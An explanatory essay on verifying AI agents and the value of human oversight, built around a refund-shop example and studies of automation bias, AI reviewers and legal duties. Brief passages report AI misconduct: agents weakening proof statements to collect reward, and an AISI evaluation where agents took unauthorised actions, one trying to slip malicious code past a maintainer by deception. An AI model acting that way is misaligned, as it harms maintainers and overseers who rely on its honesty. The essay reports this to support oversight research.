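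This works without human review, but it relies on a judgement a programmer made when choosing the name. It fails if nobody wrote down that the limit applies to the total. It may also fail if the AI system has a reason to overlook the clue. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. One remedy is to have a different agent write the specification and to lock it before proving starts.

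### Testing specifications with faulty programs

Weak specifications accept programs they should reject, and software can test for this. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a working program to produce faulty versions, called mutants. If a mutant still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses up to five mutants for each task. It first makes simple swaps, such as minus for plus, and where necessary uses a language model to create subtler faults, such as counting one item too few. *SpecSyn* (2026) uses mutants to measure and improve a specification's strength. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model instead suggests plausible but wrong outputs, and the specification is scored by the share it rejects.

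*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap the case of letters and leave every other character alone. An AI-written specification for it covered only lower-case letters and required only that each become some capital letter, so "b" could become "Q". It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification, and would have accepted an empty one too. A score based on mutants gave the AI's version 0.36, the empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The score ranks the three correctly but doesn't show what to repair. The empty specification scored above zero only because the verifier rejected one mutant for an unrelated reason.

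Whether mutants expose the problem with the 499-euro payments depends on the shop's code. Suppose the gate keeps a running total, as in the original design, but the specification is only "no payment is above 500 euros". One mutant might leave out the step that adds each payment to the total. It can then pay 499 euros repeatedly and still satisfy the specification, so the test reveals the weakness.

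Suppose the AI system misunderstood the owner and wrote both the gate and the specification without a running total. A mutant that raises the limit to 600 euros or leaves out the comparison violates the specification. But the program has no running total, so no mutant can leave out the update to it. The specification passes the test because it matches the program, which has the same error.

Examples with known answers can help check a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) discusses a function that picks the odd numbers out of a list. An earlier mutation-testing method accepted a specification that did not require the numbers to stay in order, so the output for 3, 8, 5 could be 5, 3. The paper's own method, which uses ordinary tests with expected results, rejected that specification.

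An AI system could prepare such examples for the shop and put them to the owner as questions, such as "A customer has already received 499 euros and claims another 499 euros. Should the agent pay?" The owner can answer without reading any logic, and software can then check whether the specification gives the same answer. Deciding a few particular cases is less work than reviewing a formula, but the check still relies on the owner's judgement.

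### Comparing independent specifications

The right questions are easier to find if several AI systems write specifications separately and software compares them. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) examines the idea for Dafny specifications by different AI agents. In the shop, one system might produce P₁ and another P₂:

- P₁: every payment to a customer is at most 500 euros.
- P₂: the sum of all payments to a customer is at most 500 euros.

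P₁ allows every history of payments that P₂ allows, because if positive amounts add up to at most 500, none of them can be above 500. A solver can search for a history that P₁ allows and P₂ forbids, such as two payments of 499 euros. The comparison reveals the problem with repeated payments even if nobody suspected it.

Agreement between specifications is weaker evidence that they are right when the systems that wrote them tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of misreading the owner's request. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. If the mistakes come from ambiguity in the request, both may be wrong nearly 10% of the time, and they may well choose the same wrong reading. Systems trained on similar text are especially likely to choose the same one. Proof checkers can also fail together, as they did on the invalid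 proofs that passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda.

When the specifications differ, comparing them can't show which one the owner meant. An AI system can find out by reading the shop's written policy if it includes the words "500 euros per customer". If there is no written policy, someone has to ask the owner.

### Finding bugs that break no written rule

An AI reviewer can look directly for behaviour that seems wrong, without first writing a specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which occur when software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools can detect. The simplest of the four methods worked best.

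A reviewer of this kind could read the shop's gate before launch and point out that nothing stops a customer from claiming 499 euros ten times for the same lamp. It needs only a general idea of what shops want, not a rule about totals or a second specification. A language model can pick up that idea from the large amount people have written about shops, refunds and fraud. Of the automated checks, this one comes closest to replacing a person who reads the specification and asks what is missing.

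For many bugs, the owner's opinion is hardly needed, since almost no shop wants to refund one lamp ten times. But a hotel might return ten broken lamps costing 499 euros each. The reviewer could flag these payments for the same reason, even though the hotel is owed all 4,990 euros. A total cap of 500 euros, the rule the owner originally asked for, would block nine of the hotel's ten claims. The reviewer can point this out too, but fixing it means changing the policy rather than correcting the specification.

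## Do human checkers catch what automated checks miss?

A shop's AI reviewer that spots ten claims for the same lamp will still miss other problems, and so will proofs and tests. The shop could also ask an employee to look for those problems. But a gap in automated checking is a reason for human oversight only if people notice what the automated checks miss, and an employee who approves everything the agent approves won't catch any of its mistakes.

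### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did a task. The paper compares results from different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

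The first figure is relevant to a hospital that wants to help its doctors with an AI tool, while the second matters more to the refund shop, which already has an AI agent and is deciding whether to add a clerk.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to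 overrule the AI. If so, human review will help with fewer tasks as AI improves, except where the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss on choices between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain on open-ended work such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19). The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Approving or refusing a refund is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a specification is closer to open-ended work.

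These averages come from experiments, not everyday oversight, and they treat all mistakes of one kind alike. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job from the start, which might work better than having both make the whole decision. The loss was also less clear in the newest studies, with no overall effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

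*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later update by the same team, suggests that the loss persists. In 1,955 comparisons, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The other comparisons, more than nine in ten, couldn't show whether the person had added anything to the AI.

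Human checkers may need to find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 results. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave participants this feedback. AI explanations were associated with a gain when participants also got feedback, and with a loss when they didn't. These are correlations, but they fit the refund shop, where a clerk who never finds out which approved claims were fraudulent has no way to learn when to distrust the agent.

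### Deferring to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and make some of the advice wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

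| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers didn't use a real AI product and chose how often the suggestions would be wrong, so the study can't show how often AI misleads radiologists in hospitals. But it shows that a second reader who sees the first reader's answer can lose most of their ability to correct it.

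Training doesn't reliably stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

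People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through similar diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Good evidence on this is still scarce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working alone. Their estimate of the effect on diagnostic accuracy comes from two of these studies and is compatible with anything from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always do better than the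 AI did by itself.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check independently, so they tend to rely on it most when an independent check would be most valuable. Explanations don't consistently help, and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

### Less practice, more to review

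The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Li and colleagues summarise it, automation gives operators fewer chances to practise but leaves them the hardest exceptions. A clerk who handles a hundred claims a day learns what ordinary claims look like, and so can recognise odd ones. Once the agent settles all but the two strangest, the clerk gets less practice, even though the remaining claims require more skill.

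Volume is another obstacle. If the agent settles 2,000 claims a day and one clerk has to approve them all in eight hours, the clerk has 14.4 seconds for each claim. If one claim in a thousand is fraudulent, the clerk has to spot two among 1,998 good ones. Software engineers face a similar problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

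Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined how much review goes into changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents in plain language how to behave in a software project. A careless line can change everything the agent does there, and no compiler or test checks whether a new rule is true or necessary. In a sample of 2,870 proposed changes to these files, 71.9% got no substantive review from anyone. Of the human reviews that did take place, 18.9% were approvals without any real comment. Most of the changes were submitted with changes to other files, typically four, that also needed the reviewer's attention.

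Even a careful reader can't detect an invented citation without checking outside the text. Li and colleagues mention a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication became publicly known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

### Taking the blame

Weak oversight can do harm by making people trust a system they shouldn't. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms have this effect. As Chiodo and colleagues describe his argument, the policies generally don't fix the basic flaws of controversial algorithms, but they make the algorithms look legitimate and shield agencies and vendors from accountability. Chiodo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that keeping a person in the loop makes people more willing to adopt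 AI but may make the results less accurate.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A human overseer can similarly take the blame for a failure, which protects the faulty system and lets it stay in use. The driver of the Uber test car was in this position, since she was liable for a death that the software left her almost no time to prevent.

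Both arguments are about oversight that is mostly a formality. If the shop's clerk has 14 seconds per claim, for example, the clerk's signature mostly determines who gets the blame. The arguments don't show that people can't oversee AI well, but they imply that before an organisation relies on its overseers, it should have evidence that they catch mistakes.

### A refusal and a missing equation

Sometimes a person stops an AI from causing harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive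 its maintainer. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, refused the code.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but was not reassured by the outcome. It wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Unlike the shop's clerk, the maintainer could inspect the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and could keep it out of the project by refusing approval. This one refusal doesn't show how often other maintainers would do the same. AISI's security monitoring also provided protection. It flagged unusual data transfers, which is how AISI discovered the incident. AISI's planned changes are mostly technical, including tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

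A flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash shows how much expert reviewers can miss. The flaw was in Orchard, the part of Zcash that handles private payments. To spend money there, a user supplies a proof that certain hidden numbers satisfy a list of equations, known as a circuit. One necessary equation was missing, so false numbers could pass the check. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), an attacker could have used this to create unlimited counterfeit money without anyone noticing. The flaw was there from May 2022 until an emergency fix at the start of June 2026. It had escaped "many of the world's best cryptographers" and, according to the security firm BlockSec (2026), multiple audits.

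Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Hornby knew Zcash well, directed the model to this circuit and had built special tools for the search. But the case undermines the idea that people will naturally catch what a formal check misses. A requirement had been left off a list, much like the missing rule about repeated claims for one lamp, and expert readers overlooked the omission for four years. The Zcash developers who disclosed the flaw have since begun a project to verify the circuit formally.

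### The same bugs, two kinds of reviewer

Single cases can support either side, so it is more useful to compare human and automated checks on the same faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people eventually confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the rest. The researchers chose this even split, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers catch bugs in general.

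The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments on each change. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. People had caught half of the bugs, so the human and AI reviewers together would have caught (100 + 64.2) / 2 = 82.1% of them. The AI alone caught 71.9%, so the human reviewers added about ten percentage points.

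The AI's errors overlapped somewhat with people's. The AI missed 35.8% of the bugs people had missed but only 20.4% of those people had caught, which suggests that many bugs are hard for both. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so it can't show how many of those an AI reviewer would detect.

People were relatively better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were relatively better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that can't be seen in the changed lines alone. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. But the best result on the open-source bugs rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

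AI reviewers did much worse on instruction files. Yang, He and Zhou gave three AI reviewers changes on which people had raised 1,962 valid concerns, and the AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of them. One of the three used GPT-5.5, which found 63.3% of the human-caught bugs in the other study, so a generally weak model can't fully explain the low rates. Many of the concerns were about whether a rule was true, necessary or up to date. For example, one file told agents to use a version of the programming language Go that did not exist when the rule was written.

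Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI can't substitute for human attention to these files. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they turned off the AI reviewers' web access to keep them from finding the human comments. The AI reviewers therefore couldn't look up which versions of Go existed, whereas a person could. Part of the gap may come from missing information that a search tool could supply. It's harder to look up whether a rule is necessary, since that depends on what the project's developers want.

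AI reviewers of scientific papers seem more thorough than people but also raise false alarms. In *PRISM* (2026), an AI system called Reviewer2 found 64.4% of the known critical flaws, compared with 31.1% for human reviews. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of those reported by another system. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that AI supplied more of the comments on technical details such as formal mathematics, while people concentrated on broader questions.

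The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed bugs in circuit designs but often rejected correct designs. To separate real bugs from false alarms, the paper recommends settling disagreements between reviewers by simulating the circuit, which doesn't require a person.

### Would another AI reviewer do as well?

If one AI reviewer misses a fault, a second may miss it too. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this with images of the kind people might submit as court evidence, some of them synthetic. Four AI models and a group of people judged the same images. The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair's successes and failures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

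There is similar evidence for software. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which errors in AI-written tests were more closely clustered than human errors.

This is the best experimental argument for keeping a person among the checkers, but it has limits. A low correlation with other checkers doesn't make a checker useful, because a coin toss is uncorrelated with everything and catches nothing reliably. AI models also differ enough from each other that combining them helps. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, several models together found 83.3% of the errors the researchers planted in papers, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. *RTLReviewBench* similarly recommends combining different models over asking one model several times.

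Having separate people do the work doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone.

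### What a second signature is worth

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure the overlap before it relies on a doctor and an AI model to check each other. Both diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital compares their answers with the correct ones. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 84.5% | 6.0% |
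| **Doctor wrong** | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The model is wrong in 6.0 + 1.5 = 7.5% of cases, and the doctor in 8.0 + 1.5 = 9.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.075 × 0.095). The actual figure is 1.5%, about twice as high. The doctor is still right in 6.0 / 7.5 = 80% of the cases that the model gets wrong.

How much of this the hospital gains depends on how it resolves disagreements between the doctor and the model. If the doctor always defers to the model, the error rate stays at 7.5%, however good the doctor is. If the doctor always overrules the model, the error rate rises to 9.5%, which is worse than using the model alone. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second doctor who judges the case independently. If that doctor were always right, only the 1.5% of shared errors would remain. This would require a further opinion on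 the 14% of cases where either the model or the first doctor, but not both, is wrong.

The order in which the doctor and the AI answer also matters. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI model gave its diagnosis either before or after the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. AI models can defer to people, as people do to AI, so the hospital should have the doctor and the model each record an answer before seeing the other's.

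The refund shop could do the same. A clerk who gets the agent's summary and a button marked "approve" has no evidence beyond what the agent had and has already seen its answer, so the clerk's approval adds very little evidence about the claim. The approval would be stronger evidence if the clerk examined the photo of the lamp and the customer's earlier claims and recorded a decision before seeing the agent's. With 2,000 claims a day, the clerk could do this only for a sample or for the largest payments.

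To find out whether the clerk is worth the cost, the shop could mix some claims with known faults into the real ones and count how many the clerk catches that the agent missed. It could also give the same claims to an AI system from another developer, with access to the same photos and records. The clerk might well do better on claims that depend on local knowledge, such as which hotel has just replaced its lamps. But that result would apply only to this clerk and these systems, so the shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either.

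## Must people keep authority even if every check is automated?

Suppose the shop tests its clerk and finds that the clerk catches nothing the AI reviewers miss. The owner gives the clerk another job and automates every check. A month later, an AI system analyses the year's refunds and calculates that a cap of 620 euros would keep more customers at almost no cost. It writes a second gate with that cap and proves that the gate works. Both gates have correct proofs, but the shop's cap is still 500 euros because the owner hasn't adopted the new one.

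A specification binds a system only because someone entitled to adopt it, such as the system's owner, has done so. People therefore have a role in oversight however good the automated checks are, because this role doesn't involve catching mistakes.

### Where a goal gets its authority

Li and colleagues complete their case for human judgement with this argument. They call the person or institution entitled to set and revise a system's goal its principal. The argument has four steps:

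1. To judge whether an AI system that serves human purposes is doing its job, one needs a standard.
2. A standard counts as the system's goal because a principal has set it.
3. Machines can advise on the standard, apply it and check whether a system meets it, but they do so on the principal's authority.
4. However much of this work machines take over, people or institutions therefore keep the authority to set and revise the standard.

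Authority in this sense comes from an institution's rules rather than from skill. The shop's owner can change the cap and an adviser can't, even if the adviser is far more skilled. Li and colleagues apply the same distinction to a coding agent. Once the agent can reliably identify the service it has to update, all the testing can run automatically, but a release that changes what the service is supposed to do needs the principal's approval.

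The second step is close to a definition. An AI system that chose its own goals would not refute the argument, because the argument doesn't cover such systems. The four steps therefore explain what keeping AI in human service involves, but they don't show that people will manage to keep it there. They also don't show that the principal's goals are good, which Li and colleagues leave for society to judge.

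### Would perfect verification change anything?

Even if a verifier could instantly and correctly answer every question about whether a system will satisfy a specification in the real world, the owner would still have to choose the specification. The owner could learn exactly what would follow from a cap of 500 or 620, but would still have to pick one. The authority argument therefore does not depend on verification being incomplete. It also applied to shops' refund policies before verifiers existed.

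Incompleteness does affect how often the owner has to decide. When the owner set the refund cap, nobody had thought of a hotel with ten broken lamps at 499 euros each. A perfect verifier could find such cases in advance, and the owner could settle them in an afternoon. With ordinary tools, some will turn up only later, so the owner has to stay reachable but doesn't have to watch individual refunds.

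### Control without a person in the loop

A similar idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many scholars and policy-makers agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

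Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. We can test this by asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was tracking the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, suppose the law requires a 700-euro refund and the owner wants to pay it for that reason. A refund agent that would still enforce its cap and withhold the money fails to track the owner's reasons.

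Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the requirement that this person have "a proper moral understanding". The person doesn't have to be in control at the critical moment. For example, a drunk driver who can't avoid a crash is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. A pilot who can't override a faulty collision-avoidance system may be responsible for not having checked it before the flight. If the designers made such a check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

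Neither condition requires a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who just presses a button when a light comes on has little control, and that the reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators. But formal authority is not enough to meet their conditions, so an owner who signs a specification without understanding it lacks meaningful control over the agent.

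The tracking condition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, so verification makes the condition easier to meet. A proof about the gate is evidence that the owner controls payments. Where no proof is possible, the owner has less assurance of control, and giving a clerk an "approve" button adds little assurance.

Meaningful human control remains vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can disagree about whose reasons a system should track, as the shop's finance department and complaints desk might. Someone with authority has to settle that disagreement first, so their account of control also depends on the authority argument.

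### Who answers for a chatbot?

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. Li and colleagues conclude that an institution is responsible for any standard its AI system states, and so has to specify who may set and revise those standards.

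The tribunal held the airline responsible, not any employee who might have checked the answer, so the case gives no reason to have a clerk approve every reply. Software that compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's fare rules might have caught the mistake. Even if the airline had formally verified the chatbot, it would have been just as responsible for what the chatbot told passengers.

The decision applied existing law in one Canadian province, and legislators could change such laws. They might, for example, set up an insurance fund to compensate people whom AI systems have misled. That would settle who pays, but someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should offer passengers.

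### How thin can authority become?

The authority argument is compatible with very little human activity. At one extreme, the owner authorises the agent once and never looks at it again. This may be enough for a fuel-injector pump, whose purpose never changes. It works less well for a refund cap. By 2046, inflation may have made 500 euros a small sum, and the shop may have a new owner who never agreed to the cap. Li and colleagues require authority to revise a goal as well as to set it, so an authorisation that nobody could withdraw would not meet their requirement.

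Alternatively, the agent's permission could expire every January unless the owner renews it. If the owner forgot about the agent, it would stop, but renewal could become a formality. The right interval between renewals depends on how quickly the owner's aims and the shop's circumstances change, so it doesn't automatically grow as AI improves, unlike the interval between reliability checks.

A third possibility is that people keep a standing power to stop the agent. Li and colleagues cite "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, which models when a robot does better by letting a person switch it off. The agent is uncertain about U, the value of an action to its owner. Acting without asking is worth E[U], the average value the agent expects, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent defers to an owner with perfect judgement, the owner allows the action only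 when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

For example, the agent might think that a new kind of settlement has a 60% chance of gaining the owner 10 euros and a 40% chance of losing 20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 euros, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6 euros. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. Deferring is therefore better than doing nothing if the owner is wrong less than 43% of the time.

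If the agent is instead 99% sure that the settlement is good, and its estimate is accurate, acting is worth 9.7 euros and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. Deferring is better only if the owner is wrong less than 2% of the time. This reason for an off switch therefore weakens as AI gets better at working out what people want. The owner's authority doesn't weaken in the same way, because it includes the right to stop the agent even for a poor reason.

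The power to stop also has to work in practice. Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorised change of goal still takes effect once a system is running. Verification can help here, since the shop could prove that the gate pays nothing after the owner switches it off, much as it proved the cap. But the owner also needs to find out what the agent is doing to know when to use the switch.

### Letting AI choose the goals

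Owners already let managers set many goals, so the shop's owner could tell an AI system to choose the best refund cap and change it as needed. The AI would have a better command of the refund data than the owner. It might also predict what the owner would decide after a week's thought, and so improve on his or her hasty decisions. If the owner cared only about profit, an AI with broader instructions might treat customers more fairly. If AI chose better goals in every respect, people would be worse off keeping the choice for themselves.

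One reply is that delegating is itself an exercise of authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin for the result. An owner who lets an AI system set the cap is responsible in the same way. This is right, but it makes the authority argument much less informative, because an owner whose only instruction is "do what is best" formally remains in charge even though the AI makes nearly every decision that matters.

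Another reply is that calling an option "best" requires choosing what to aim for. A cap of 400 euros might be the most profitable, while 700 might be the fairest to customers. Li and colleagues note that a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are different targets for an AI system. When these conflict, more accurate predictions don't determine which should take priority.

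Delegation can also be hard to reverse. An owner who hasn't thought about refunds for ten years may no longer be able to tell whether the AI's cap is reasonable. Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that control includes the ability to set and reset goals, and that AI may need to remain an adviser on higher-level goals. As a compromise, the shop's owner could require a cap between 300 and 800 euros, have the gate enforce that range, and let the AI choose the exact amount.

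These replies don't fully answer someone who cares only about results. If AI chose better goals, that person would have no reason to reserve the choice for people. Others think people are entitled to run their own affairs even if AI would run them better. This is a disagreement about values, and neither proofs nor their limits can settle it.

### What law and policy require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for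 policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts. One reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

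Article 14 comes closest to addressing incomplete verification in its reference to reducing risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The wording implies that other safeguards may leave some risk, but it doesn't imply that proofs could never remove that risk. A developer with a complete proof would still have to provide for human oversight, although the measures only need to be proportionate to the risk.

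*Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains these duties. They are meant partly to ensure that people use systems as intended and deal with their effects over time. The recital also recommends, where appropriate, built-in constraints that a system can't override, and the refund gate is one such constraint. The Act therefore treats technical limits and human oversight as complementary.

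Manheim and Homewood use "control" for preventing failures, such as with a stop button, and "oversight" for later review or governance. They object that the Act presents human oversight as effective without evidence and leaves standards bodies to work out what it means. They want developers to specify, for each risk, how people are involved, what has to be true for the method to work and how it could fail. Some systems would not meet this requirement. When AI changes complex code, for example, engineers can test the result or prove properties of it, but watching the changes as they happen achieves little, because even the code's developers often don't understand what the changes will do.

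Their own argument for keeping people involved during operation does rest partly on incompleteness, since it applies where engineers haven't fully formalised a system's limits. The need for people there shrinks as engineers formalise more. Whether to deploy a system at all is a governance decision, and it stays with people even if proofs improve. Manheim and Homewood add that the law sometimes requires a person to be accountable, and that oversight can support this accountability but doesn't guarantee it.

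Courts may also have to decide when poor oversight counts as negligence. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* starts from the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use. Under this formula, people are negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. For example, skipping a 2,000-euro audit is negligent if the audit would prevent a 1% risk of losing 500,000 euros, because the expected loss is 5,000 euros.

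The formula fails when no person could oversee the AI effectively. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor has no practical way to verify the result, so B is effectively infinite. Htin therefore proposes duties for the organisations that develop or use AI. Those that use it would have to design the work so that people can really intervene, for instance by having judges record their reasoning before they see an AI's risk score. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, the law would presume its developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. Both groups would have to monitor their systems and report failures.

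Htin's case rests mostly on the limits of human attention, and partly on how hard it is to test a neural network with billions of parameters. But the formula could also favour automated checks. If the expected loss is 5,000 euros, a shop would not be negligent for refusing to spend 300,000 euros on a proof. If AI cut the price to 1,000 euros, the shop might be negligent for relying on a clerk instead.

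Safety cases combine proofs and human authority in one document. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The shop might claim that the yearly chance of a double payment taking anyone over the cap is below 1%. Its evidence could be the proof about the gate and a record of three million payments without a repeat. Formal methods are only one of the paper's seven families of evidence, which also include expert judgement and data from everyday use.

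A safety case is meant to show that a system is "acceptably safe", but evidence alone can't determine what is acceptable. If the estimated risk of a double payment is 0.5%, someone with the authority to accept that risk on the shop's behalf has to decide whether to do so. Software can help assemble the safety case and check it for gaps without taking over that decision.

Of all these approaches, safety cases depend most on the limits of verification, because better proofs would leave less risk to accept. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases, which rely heavily on deduction from a fixed design, don't suit modern AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that uses it. Such an update could outdate the shop's evidence, so the owner would need to renew the authorisation after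 major changes as well as every January.

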